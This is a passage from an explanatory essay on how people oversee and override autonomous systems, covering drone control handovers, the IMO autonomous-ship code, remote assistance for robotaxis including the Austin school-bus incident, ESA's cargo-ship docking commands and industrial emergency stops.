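This was the first crash of an uncrewed aircraft that the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, had investigated. The agency named the pilot's failure to follow the checklist as the probable cause and issued 22 safety recommendations (NTSB, 2007). The pilot had 3,571 hours of flying experience but only 27 in this type of aircraft, according to the NTSB's brief. The final report also cited the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station, according to the flight-safety magazine AeroSafety World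 (2007).

Control passed between two consoles at Nogales, but a supervisor taking over from an autopilot faces the same hazard. A checklist is a weak defence because people have to remember to use it, and they are most likely to forget when their console has just frozen. The design also allowed a mismatched lever to take effect immediately. Blocking the transfer until the levers matched would have prevented this, but it could also have left the aircraft with nobody in command while the pilot looked for the mismatch. A better design might keep the engine at its last setting until the pilot moved the lever to match it.

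### Locking out conflicting commands

Two people can also interfere with each other when both have working controls. *Augmenting Automated Control Software to Interact with Multiple Humans* (Martin, Schreckenghost and Bonasso, 2004) addresses this problem in NASA's water recycling system, which ran largely unattended. Engineers sometimes had to clean, repair or recalibrate the system while the control software kept running its pumps and valves. The researchers wanted to prevent people and software from undoing each other's work or damaging a pump by making it draw from a blocked source.

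A user requests permission for a job, such as replacing a filter membrane. The software works out which parts of the plant the job affects, compares the current settings of eight valves and ten pumps with those the job requires, and reports any differences. It grants the request if nobody else holds a conflicting permission, then prepares the plant once the user agrees to continue. If any of this preparation must be done by hand, the software prompts the user and waits for confirmation, because manual valves usually have no position sensors. When everything is ready, it prompts the user to begin. The user releases the permission after finishing the job.

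The rule for granting permission treats the plant as a hierarchy, with the whole system at the top and four subsystems below it. If Auth(*a*, *x*) means that agent *a* may act on component *x*, then a request from *b* for *x* succeeds only if, for every agent *a*,

¬Auth(*a*, *x*), and ¬Auth(*a*, *y*) for every *y* that is part of *x* or contains *x*.

An engineer can take control of a component only if nobody already holds it, anything inside it or anything it belongs to. One engineer can flush the membranes in one subsystem while another works on a different subsystem. But replacing the membranes means putting the neighbouring subsystems on standby, so that job needs permission for the whole plant and has to wait for both engineers to finish.

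The software also suspends automatic shutdowns that would interrupt manual work. The plant normally shuts down if the pressure in certain tubes leaves its usual range, so the software disables this protection while an engineer clears those tubes by hand. Someone or something has to restore it afterwards, and Martin and colleagues were still working out which settings the software could safely restore when two jobs overlapped. The bolting robot, by contrast, keeps its force limit during manual control and stops if the operator pushes too hard. The robot's approach seems better for anomalies, as long as the safeguard does not rely on the faulty part, because a supervisor may need to overrule a bad heading but rarely needs to exceed a force limit that protects the arm.

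A lock can also keep out the person who most needs to act. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that enforcing it could stop someone from dealing with an emergency on a life-support system, or let a minor job block an urgent one. They did not fully enforce it, so users could bypass the software and anyone could switch off a pump by hand. The researchers were developing a way to override a refusal and notify the other affected users. That seems the right compromise, because it prevents accidental conflicts while still allowing deliberate intervention. However, the system supported only four maintenance jobs, and the researchers did not measure how well the lock worked in an emergency.

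### Override in the code for autonomous ships

International rules for shipping now include several of these steps. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships, but it is not mandatory. The adopted text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026).

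The Code defines "override" as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The lift operator who reopens the doors is not overriding the lift in this sense, because the operator only issues a single command. An override should be possible from any location that can control navigation. The override mechanism should be simple to operate, independent of the systems it controls, and able to give control immediately. Independence matters most to the argument about consent, because if the override passes through the navigation software, a fault in that software can disable both navigation and the override.

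The Code also requires a human master to be responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and to have the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre on land, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. A new master should have enough time to become familiar with the ship and develop situation awareness before accepting responsibility.

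The provisions on transferring control closely resemble the six steps. Operators should be able to control the ship from only one location at a time, and both the ship and the remote centre should clearly show which location has control. The ship should remain under control throughout the transfer. If an emergency alarm sounds, designated operators, including the master, should be able to take control until the emergency is over.

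Some of these aims conflict when time is short. The Code calls for an immediate override, but also for ample time and information before a person assumes responsibility. Operators must always be ready to take over an autonomous function without putting the task at risk. Bainbridge's work on lost skill and attention suggests that this is too much to expect of someone who has watched a ship steer itself for hours. The Code does include training, emergency drills and watchkeeping duties meant to keep people attentive. But it sets goals, and designers and national authorities have to work out by experiment how many seconds a master needs to take over.

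An intruder could also use an override that bypasses the ship's judgement. The Code calls for a separate mechanism to cut off a remote centre's communications and control if that centre's security is compromised. The ship should then enter a fallback state, or control should pass to another location, which may be the ship itself. A ship must therefore be able to reject some commands. It needs to check that an order came from the master, but it should not make the final decision on whether the order is wise.

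For now, the Code is better evidence of what regulators want than of what works. IMO (2026) expects to gather experience with the voluntary version before adopting a mandatory one by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

### Driving a car from a distance

A person controlling a car remotely has much less time to act. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can take control of a vehicle and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Nearly all the other companies, including Waymo, leave the driving to the car. Tesla's limit allows a remote driver to move a stranded car out of a junction, but not to steer one away from a collision at normal traffic speed. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so it is unclear how much Tesla relies on remote driving.

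A remote driver's picture of the road is always slightly out of date, and each command takes time to reach the car. The companies gave Markey's office the following figures for one-way latency. A dash means the office reported no figure.

| Company | Average one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | – |
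| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to operator, 80 ms from operator to car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | not provided | not provided |

The companies supplied these figures themselves and may have measured them differently. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but found no equivalent threshold for remote assistance. Most of the figures come from companies that use their connections for assistance. Tesla, for which the threshold matters most, gave no figure.

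The effect of latency on a remote driver can still be estimated for a hypothetical car with Motional's delays. An obstacle appears in the road. The video takes 300 ms to reach the operator, who needs 1 second to react, and the braking command takes 80 ms to return. If the car keeps a constant speed *v*, the distance it covers before it begins to brake is

*d* = *v* × (video delay + reaction time + command delay) = *v* × 1.38 seconds.

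At 10 mph, or about 4.5 metres per second, the car travels 6.2 metres before braking begins. At 30 mph, it travels 18.5 metres. If the brakes then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, it needs another 2 metres to stop from 10 mph and another 18 metres from 30 mph. The total is about 8 metres at 10 mph and more than 36 metres at 30 mph.

Most of the 1.38 seconds is the operator's reaction time. At 30 mph, halving both network delays would shorten the distance travelled before braking by only 2.5 metres, while slowing to 10 mph would shorten it by more than 12 metres. This supports a low speed limit for remote driving. But these figures are averages, and an emergency may coincide with a bad connection. If the delay in each direction rose to May Mobility's worst case of 500 ms, the car would travel 27 metres at 30 mph before it began to brake.

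Latency also makes steering harder. In this example, the operator sees the effect of turning the wheel only after 380 ms, because the command has to reach the car and the new picture has to come back. An operator who sees no response may turn the wheel further and then have to turn it back.

The example also assumes that the operator is already driving, and an operator who first has to take over will need more time. The fastest transfer in the bolting trials took 3 seconds. In that time, a car moving at 10 mph would travel about 13 metres before the operator could act. A remote driver should therefore take over only after the car has stopped, and a car moving towards danger has to brake by itself.

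### What the interface must show

An interface for direct control must show who is in control, which mode the system is in and how old the displayed data is. It must also show the information a supervisor needs to diagnose an anomaly.

If two people each believe the other is steering, no one is steering the vehicle. It is also dangerous for a supervisor to wrongly believe they have control, because they may wait for the vehicle to respond to commands it is not following. Each control position should therefore show which person or software is in charge. Under the MASS Code, remote operators should also know which systems they can control and whether the connection is working.

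*Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2023) describes an interface for rescue robots in which the operator can use one gamepad to drive the robot and to control its arm and gripper, so what a stick does depends on the current mode. This is the same hazard as the levers at Nogales. To make the mode hard to miss, the whole interface changes colour with it. It is blue when the robot is autonomous, orange when the operator is driving, vermilion when the operator is using the arm and bluish-green in a safe mode. The researchers chose colours that colour-blind people can tell apart. A separate indicator shows what the gamepad currently controls, including whether forward and backward are reversed.

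The age of the picture is harder to judge by eye, because a frozen image of a moving robot looks like a live image of a stationary one. Fabian and von Stryk put the latency and frame rate in the corner of each camera view. For a road vehicle, expressing the delay as a distance might be more useful than expressing it as a time. A picture 300 ms old shows a car 1.3 metres behind its true position at 10 mph and 4 metres behind it at 30 mph. The interface could mark the estimated true position on the image, or warn the driver when the picture is too old for the current speed.

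Fabian and von Stryk based their design on published guidelines and used it successfully in several robotics competitions. They did not report an experiment comparing it with an interface without these features, so it is unclear how many mistakes the colours or latency figures prevented. The collision in the bolting trials also shows that an operator can overlook information on the screen.

They also warn that operators should not rely on the interface's emergency stop button in critical situations, because its signal travels over an ordinary network and may not arrive. The physical stop buttons in their system trigger the stop directly and only notify the software that they have done so, which gives a person standing nearby control that does not depend on the software. A remote supervisor has no such button, since every command has to cross the connection. If the connection fails, even an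 override that is independent of the driving software fails too, so the vehicle must be able to reach safety by itself.

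## The case for advising a system that keeps control

A car that can reach safety by itself does not need a remote driver, but it may still need help interpreting what is in front of it. Suppose workers have set out traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The car can measure the position of every cone and still fail to identify which lane the workers meant to close. A person watching the video can often see this quickly and tell the car without taking over the driving.

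Waymo's taxi service uses this division of labour. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how remote staff answer specific questions sent by a vehicle, whose software then uses or rejects the answers. The work is divided this way because some conditions change faster than others. A cyclist can swerve in half a second, so the onboard computer, which has the newest data, should steer and brake. A row of cones means the same thing for hours, so an answer that arrives five seconds late is still correct. A remotely driven car keeps moving while its driver reacts, but when a car has stopped to send a question, the delay only makes its passengers wait a little longer.

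Advising also demands less of a person than driving remotely. A remote driver has to know about everything near the car, while an adviser only has to answer one question and can tell from it where to look. This reduces the out-of-the-loop problem but doesn't eliminate it, because someone who hasn't seen any of the trip may misread a few seconds of video.

The vehicle should still be safe if nobody replies to its request. Gerardo Interiano, an executive at the driverless truck company Aurora, wrote to Senator Markey that a truck whose request goes unanswered must get itself to safety, for example by pulling off the freeway (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, 2026). Aurora's trucks also have no remote controls for steering, braking or accelerating, so an intruder who broke into the connection could not drive one.

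### One exchange from question to answer

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) uses the cones as an example. The car slows or stops and sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. Software routes the question to an available agent certified for that kind of request. The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras beside a 3D model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the footage to see how the scene developed. The agent then answers or, in a harder case, proposes a path. The car checks the reply against its current sensor data, then follows, delays or rejects it. The agent returns to a general pool and may next help a different car.

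According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the car receives an answer within "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent spends looking and typing. The car keeps working on the problem in the meantime and usually resolves it before the agent replies. It may also send a query as an extra check when it could have continued with confidence.

In the letter's example of a delayed reply, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent then proposed that the car rejoin the road, and it did.

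Some companies have the vehicle propose a plan first. When a Motional car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, it stops and sends an agent a description of the situation and a plan. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked stretch. May Mobility's agents also approve choices that would take a vehicle outside its usual driving behaviour. Approving a plan is probably quicker than drawing one up, but agents may come to trust the vehicle's proposals too much, as people sometimes do with other automated recommendations.

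### Forms of advice

Advice can supply a single fact or change the purpose of the trip. The table orders the forms of advice by how much of the decision the operator takes over.

| Form | Example | What the vehicle can check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Are this bus's stop signals active? | Very little, if it asked because its own evidence was unclear |
| Description | Which lane do the cones close? | Whether the open lane is free of obstacles |
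| Approval | May I change lanes twice to pass this queue? | Whether the manoeuvre is still safe when it begins |
| Waypoint or path | Pull into that driveway to let the truck through | Whether anything is in the way |
| Route | Avoid this street | Whether the other streets are open, as far as its map shows |
| Changed goal | Stop the trip and wait at the kerb | Whether it can reach the kerb safely |

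Waymo's cars do not normally use private driveways, but in the driveway example an agent's guidance helped one make room for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes an agent changing a car's goal after a collision. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a child who had run out between waiting vehicles. The child reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

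An operator's one-word answer to a car's query can be harder for the car to check than a proposed path. A path specifies a particular movement, but the car's sensors can show whether the path is clear. Answering "no" doesn't directly tell the car to move, but it may remove the car's only reason for staying stopped.

Some commands are close to direct control. Tesla's letter lists changes to a waypoint or destination, which leave the driving to the car, and a "nudge", a short movement forwards or backwards at low speed. With a nudge, the person decides on the movement itself, and Tesla's remote driving gives the person still more control.

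### Waymo's Event Response Team

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 vehicles. Half of its agents worked in Arizona and Michigan and half in two cities in the Philippines. Their simplest tasks include checking whether a car is empty or clean. The most complex tasks go to the Event Response Team, whose senior agents are all based in the United States. This team responds to collisions, talks to passengers and police, arranges towing and collects the data that regulators require.

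Even these agents do not drive the cars. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a Waymo got in the way of an ambulance responding to a shooting in Austin, Texas. The ambulance took another route, and a police officer had to move the car by hand. Waymo said the episode lasted less than three minutes, and police said it had no serious consequences.

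According to the company's letter, Waymo does have a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the team can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, for a short distance and at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training.

Latency is a minor concern at 2 mph, because a car moves only about 13 centimetres in the 150 ms that a signal takes from Waymo's American centres. It is harder to say whether using the tool still counts as giving advice. Waymo says its staff cannot start driving a car remotely, and the fixed speed and angles leave the agent few choices. But the agent decides that the car should move, and roughly where, which makes the tool similar to Tesla's nudge. Waymo does not say in the letter whether the car can refuse. The tool also lends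 some support to the case for direct control, since a company that relies on advice has still prepared for a car that cannot get itself out of a traffic lane.

### German technical supervision and the American drone proposal

Germany wrote a similar division of authority into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The law requires autonomous vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who need not watch the vehicle constantly but must be able to deactivate autonomous driving at any time. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself in a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve one, but the vehicle must still refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

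Under this arrangement, the vehicle makes the unusual manoeuvre only if the supervisor approves it and the software assesses it as safe, so either can keep the vehicle where it is. This partly answers the objection that a supervisor who can only advise has no remedy when the software is wrong. A supervisor who can always switch off the driving function can at least prevent the next mistake, though this may not get the vehicle out of a bad position.

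Drones need a different arrangement because they cannot pull over and wait. In August 2025, the FAA proposed rules, known as Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. A person would supervise largely automated flights through simplified commands, such as to land or return, instead of flying the drone manually. These commands are orders, but they resemble advice in that the drone determines how to carry them out.

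The proposal was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The FAA had reopened comments until 11 February on how drones and crewed aircraft detect each other and who gives way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that a White House office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the legal deadline for publishing it was 7 December. Large changes seem unlikely. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, the Department of Transportation's chief of staff said the final rule would be very close to what was already public.

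### The Austin school bus

The best-documented failure of remote advice happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended the two stop arms on the driver's side. The street has two through-lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no barrier down the middle, so Texas law required drivers on both sides to stop. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry.

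An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left of the two eastbound through-lanes, and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the right eastbound lane before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".

The Waymo set off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

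The car in Austin had correctly stopped before it requested advice, and it was safe while it stood still. This is consistent with the companies' argument that their vehicles are safe without advice, but wrong advice can still make such a vehicle unsafe.

Markey's office asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated video. The agent was in Michigan and probably had a US licence, and Waymo reports the same typical latency for both of its American centres. Neither a missing licence nor a slow connection seems likely to explain the agent's answer, although the NTSB has not said what the agent saw or why they gave that answer.

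### Whether a vehicle can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. His staff concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on those assurances. How much doubt it casts depends on what each company claimed.

Waymo wrote that its system refuses unsafe *path* suggestions, based on conditions at that moment, and that it tests this in every software release. The Austin incident doesn't contradict that claim, taken literally, because nobody gave the car a path, and its own path past the bus may well have been clear. Zoox made a broader claim, that its vehicles would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality", even if the adviser's information was out of date. The "No" in Austin did conflict with reality, and the Waymo acted on it. Zoox's software may behave differently, but Zoox did not explain how a vehicle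 would recognise such a conflict.

The case for advice is that the machine senses well and the person understands what things mean. A vehicle can check advice about space, because it can sense whether a lane is empty, but it is poorly placed to check advice about meaning, because it asks for that advice when it can't interpret the situation itself. Better software would reduce this difficulty but not remove it.

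It may still have some evidence, and how it combines that with the answer matters a great deal. Suppose a car's cameras suggest a 90% chance that a bus's signals are active, and agents answer correctly 98% of the time, whether the signals are on or off. If the agent says "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%.

Even with a very reliable agent, the risk is far too high for the car to drive past children. The car should stay where it is and ask again. If a second agent also says "No", and the two make their mistakes independently, the risk falls to about 0.4%. Two people watching the same unclear video may well make the same mistake, so the true figure would be higher.

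These numbers are invented. Waymo says its cars do not rely solely on what an agent tells them, but neither its 2024 explanation nor its letter shows how the cars weigh an agent's answer against their own evidence. The Austin car's evidence may have been almost evenly balanced, in which case following a confident "No" would have been more reasonable.

Waymo's public defence concerns its overall record. When the NTSB opened its investigation, before the agent's answer became public, the company's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that Waymo performed better around school buses than human drivers, whose violations in the Austin district had exceeded 10,000 a year. His statement appears in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving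 cars for about 30 years, disagrees in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. He puts Waymo's record on school buses at perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, which he presents as a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Peña gave no rate that would allow a comparison, and neither he nor Koopman addresses how often advice is wrong.

Advice also does not explain every school bus incident. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its vehicles over a software defect. Vehicles that had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes set off again before its signals were off, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo had finished updating the software by mid-November, but most of the incidents the regulator identified happened later, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*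 (2026) reports. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Footage from a bus camera looks the same whether a car set off because of its own software or an agent's answer, so only the company's logs can show how many of these incidents involved advice.

As of September 2026, the NTSB was still investigating and had not determined a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

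### What the interface must provide

The Austin case suggests several changes to how a vehicle asks for advice. These suggestions rest on one preliminary account, and the NTSB may find causes that none of them would address.

The first is neutral wording, with one question at a time. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions. A "no" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that the bus has its signals off, or that the agent cannot see any signals. The wording also suggests what the agent should expect to find. A more neutral version would ask what the lights on the vehicle ahead are doing and then, separately, about the stop arms.

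Agents also need to be able to answer "unsure" without penalty. The NTSB does not say whether the agent in Austin had this option. Waymo judges its agents partly on how quickly they handle requests, and it withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. An agent under both pressures who can answer only "yes" or "no" may guess. An answer of "unsure" should keep the car where it is and send the question to someone more experienced.

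The video has to be recent and long enough to answer the question. A flashing light is dark part of the time, so a single frame can show an active signal as off, while a few seconds of footage would show it flashing. As with direct control, the screen should show how old the picture is. The answer can also go out of date, because a bus driver may switch on the signals a moment after an agent correctly says they are off. The software could link each answer to the moment of video the agent based it on, and discard the answer if the scene has since changed.

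One wrong answer to a query is sometimes much more dangerous than the other. If the agent in Austin had wrongly said "yes", the car would have waited for no reason, but a wrong "no" could have killed a child. In such cases, the more dangerous answer should require a second check, such as another agent or a different camera. To avoid influencing the agent, the interface should hide the car's own assessment until the agent has replied, and then point out any disagreement.

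Second checks would double the work on some requests, which matters most when many vehicles ask for help at once, as they did during a blackout in San Francisco. For school buses, there may be a solution that takes less work. A bus normally drives off once the children are on board, so a car could wait and ask for help only if the bus stays much longer than usual.

### How often people help

The seven companies gave Markey different reasons for declining to say how often their staff help the vehicles. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that the number of requests means little, because its cars resolve most requests before an agent replies. It also said that requests per mile had fallen over time. May Mobility argued that companies measure this help differently, so comparisons could mislead people.

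Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The change suggests that its vehicles have become better at going round such obstacles. But these figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether the total number of requests fell or rose.

Waymo's objection to counting raw requests is fair, but it does not apply to counting the answers its cars act on. The number of those answers affects how much harm mistakes can do. Waymo provides about 400,000 trips a week. If one trip in ten depended on an agent's answer, and one answer in a thousand was wrong, its cars would act on about 40 wrong answers a week. If only one trip in a thousand depended on an answer, they would act on fewer than two wrong answers a month. Without the real figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the Austin incident was a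 rare accident or an ordinary error that cameras on a bus happened to record.

Markey also asked for details of any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there had been none. Waymo declined to answer, citing confidentiality, in a letter dated 17 February 2026. That was five weeks after the wrong answer in Austin, which the NTSB made public on 3 March.

Markey's report also covers who gives the advice. Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote staff overseas, and those agents need a local driving licence, not an American one. Waymo replies that it trains them in the rules of the roads where its cars drive and retrains all agents every six months. The licence matters because interpreting a scene requires some knowledge of traffic rules. But a licence tests general knowledge, and the agent who made the mistake in Austin was in Michigan, not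 overseas. An exam on the specific questions that cars send, which Waymo says it already gives, is probably a better safeguard.

When the report came out on 31 March, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) said the senator had asked the road safety regulator to investigate and was preparing a bill. The bill would set standards for remote staff's location, qualifications and connection latency, and would require companies to report on their use of these staff.

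Waymo has meanwhile found new uses for advice. In a separate 2026 recall over its cars' behaviour in freeway construction zones, it changed the software so that the cars recognise these zones better and slow down. According to NHTSA (2026), the remedy also enables more remote assistance when a car enters one. Freeway traffic moves much faster than traffic on East Oltorf Street, and a car that stops to wait for an answer may itself be in danger.

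## The case for emergency procedures prepared in advance

Asking questions, taking the controls and giving advice all require someone to think while time runs out. People who are startled and rushed tend to settle on the first explanation that fits, overlook readings that contradict it and skip steps they know well. Advocates of prepared procedures conclude that engineers and operators should decide what to do beforehand, when they have time to argue and run tests. In an emergency, the supervisor then only has to recognise a condition and carry out a practised action.

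In the ferry example, the supervisor took 15 seconds to understand the fault. With a rule to press a stop button whenever the ferry leaves a marked channel, the supervisor might need only 3 seconds to recognise that it has left, and the total time would fall from 25 seconds to 13.

The international standard for emergency stop buttons, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), takes this idea furthest. Designers must consider the effects of a stop in advance and build it so that the person deciding whether to press the button does not have to.

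An emergency rule prepared in advance needs a condition that people can recognise reliably and an action that does little harm when they are mistaken. The alarm at Ladbroke Grove would have been a poor trigger because only about 1% of alarms required the signaller to act. A rule to stop all nearby trains at every alarm would have stopped them unnecessarily about 99 times out of 100.

### The docking panel for Europe's cargo ship

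The European Space Agency (ESA) flew five Automated Transfer Vehicles (ATVs), which were uncrewed cargo ships, to the International Space Station between 2008 and 2015. Each one steered itself to the docking port while two astronauts watched on a video screen, because the station had no window facing the approaching ship. The astronauts had a panel with 16 buttons. According to ESA's ATV blog, twelve adjusted the camera and the picture, and the other four interrupted the approach.

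| Command | What the ATV did | When the crew could use it |
|---|---|---|
| HOLD | Stayed where it was | For an anomaly that called for a pause |
| RETREAT | Went back to its previous waiting point | For an anomaly that called for more distance |
| ESCAPE | Flew to a safe distance | Within 20 m, if the ship left its approach corridor or its safety system had a problem |
| ABORT | Flew away as in ESCAPE, using separate equipment | As a last resort, if the main computers or piloting hardware failed completely |

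The conditions for ESCAPE and ABORT come from ESA's *Astronaut's role in mission control*. Those for HOLD and RETREAT follow from what the commands did, since both were useful only while the ship could still control its position. The consequences became more serious down the list, from losing some time with a HOLD to possibly ending the mission with an ABORT.

The crew's task changed when the ship came within 20 metres. If something failed further out, they mainly had to report it to mission control, which had more data and enough time to make the best decision. Closer in, they could send the ship away themselves. ESA's *ATV Jules Verne automated ship docks to the ISS* (2008) records that the ATV made its final approach at 7 centimetres per second in the first docking. At that speed, 20 metres takes nearly five minutes. That left limited time for a decision, because a 20-tonne ship needs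 time to reverse and control centres in Toulouse, Moscow and Houston shared the work on the ground.

The boundary determined in advance whose decision took priority, so nobody had to discuss it during an emergency. The party without priority could still act. The crew could start a collision avoidance manoeuvre as soon as radio contact began, 40 to 50 kilometres away, and the flight director in Toulouse could stop the approach even if the astronauts saw nothing wrong.

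The crew also tried the commands in flight on 31 March 2008, when the first ATV, Jules Verne, flew to within 11 metres of the station. The astronauts sent it back to 19 metres with Retreat and then away with Escape, according to ESA's *Impressive dress-rehearsal for Jules Verne ATV* (2008). Controllers on the ground confirmed that they could send Hold, Retreat and a further command, Resume.

A training session described on ESA's blog shows how much judgement the crew still had to use. In the simulation, the ATV drifted out of its corridor, and the rule at that distance was to press ESCAPE. The astronaut Alexander Gerst had already unscrewed the covers over both emergency buttons when he saw that the ship was approaching at more than 0.15 metres per second, about a centimetre per second too fast. He pressed ABORT instead, and his instructors passed him. Either button would have sent a working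 ship away, so choosing the wrong one was much less dangerous than hesitating.

### Why ABORT had its own hardware and software

ESCAPE relied on the ATV's main system to fly the ship to safety, so it was no help if that system had failed. ABORT therefore used a separate computer with its own thrusters, electrical system and command network. The astronaut Jean-François Clervoy, who advised the project, explained in ESA's *Jules Verne demonstrates flawless Collision Avoidance Maneuver* (2008) that the emergency mode also had its own software, batteries and sensors, and shared only the propellant with the main system.

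Separate software is as important as separate hardware. A second computer running the same program protects against a broken chip, but a bug in the program can affect both computers.

This independent equipment could also act without the crew. A "Monitoring and Safing Unit" tracked the approach with its own sensors and could shut out the normal systems and command a collision avoidance manoeuvre. The glossary in GlobalSpec's *Automated Rendezvous and Docking of Spacecraft* defines this manoeuvre as a fixed boost that takes the arriving ship safely clear under all approach conditions, so neither the crew nor the computer had to diagnose the fault or plan a route.

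When ESA tested the manoeuvre on 14 March 2008, well away from the station, the thrusters fired for 200 seconds while the ship was in a minimal "survival" mode with its normal control systems shut down. About 60 controllers followed the test and then worked through a lengthy recovery. If anything had gone wrong in survival mode, they would have found it very difficult to get the spacecraft back. This risk and the long recovery explain why ABORT was the last resort.

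The first docking required none of the safety manoeuvres, and the last, in August 2014, needed no intervention either, according to ESA's *Doing what ATV does best* (2014). The tests show that the commands worked, but not how well a crew would have chosen between them in a real emergency.

### The preparation behind four buttons

Charlotte Beskow, an ESA engineer who worked on all five flights, writes in her slides, *The ESA Automated Transfer Vehicle*, that the operations team discussed possible failures at length with engineers, controllers and astronauts from Europe, the United States and Russia. They recorded who would do what, and what would happen if something failed, in a 14-volume reference work. The crew had a "cheat sheet" of possible malfunctions and responses.

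The designers also had to ensure that the ATV could still do everything after one failure, though after a second it only had to be safe for the station and for people on the ground. The fourth ATV lost a complete set of propulsion equipment on its way to the station because of a faulty pressure sensor, and finished the approach with the remaining equipment.

Practice kept the procedures usable. Michael Markus, who trained astronauts for the dockings, said that trainers simulate failures repeatedly because real ones are so unlikely that people risk becoming complacent. ESA's *ATV operations training the team* describes how ground teams also rehearsed an approach that ended in an escape manoeuvre, without knowing beforehand what they would face. If they had known which fault was coming, they would have practised the response but not how to recognise when to use it.

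### Emergency stops on industrial machines

A factory worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has much less time to respond than an astronaut. Industrial emergency stops therefore give the worker only one action to take, but engineers must still decide how the machine should stop. The electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for robot arms.

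| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Permitted as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | It slows down under control, then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | It slows down under control | On | No |

A category 0 stop needs the least working equipment, but it makes a robot arm's movement less predictable. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, which helps if people or equipment are beside it, but its controller has to keep working for a moment longer. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety-related part of its control system has a fault.

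A Category 2 stop leaves the motors powered, so the machine can start again quickly. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, explains that engineers may not use this stop to shut down a machine when there is danger.

Under ISO's standard, a single human action must trigger the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and take priority over every other function, without disabling protections such as fire suppression or the release of a trapped person. The machine stays stopped until someone resets the emergency stop device, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. Each device normally stops the whole machine, but designers may limit it to one section if stopping everything would create new hazards, according to ISO's published extract.

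ISO also bars designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other protection, and its standard excludes machines that an emergency stop would not make safer. The assurance that nobody has to weigh the effects of pressing the button therefore applies only where designers have established that stopping helps. Some stops have caused harm, and a designer who copies the button without doing that analysis leads operators to trust a stop that may be dangerous.

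### Fallbacks that start without the supervisor

If the connection fails or the operator does not respond, the system needs a fallback it can start by itself. Engineers in different fields have arrived at similar designs.

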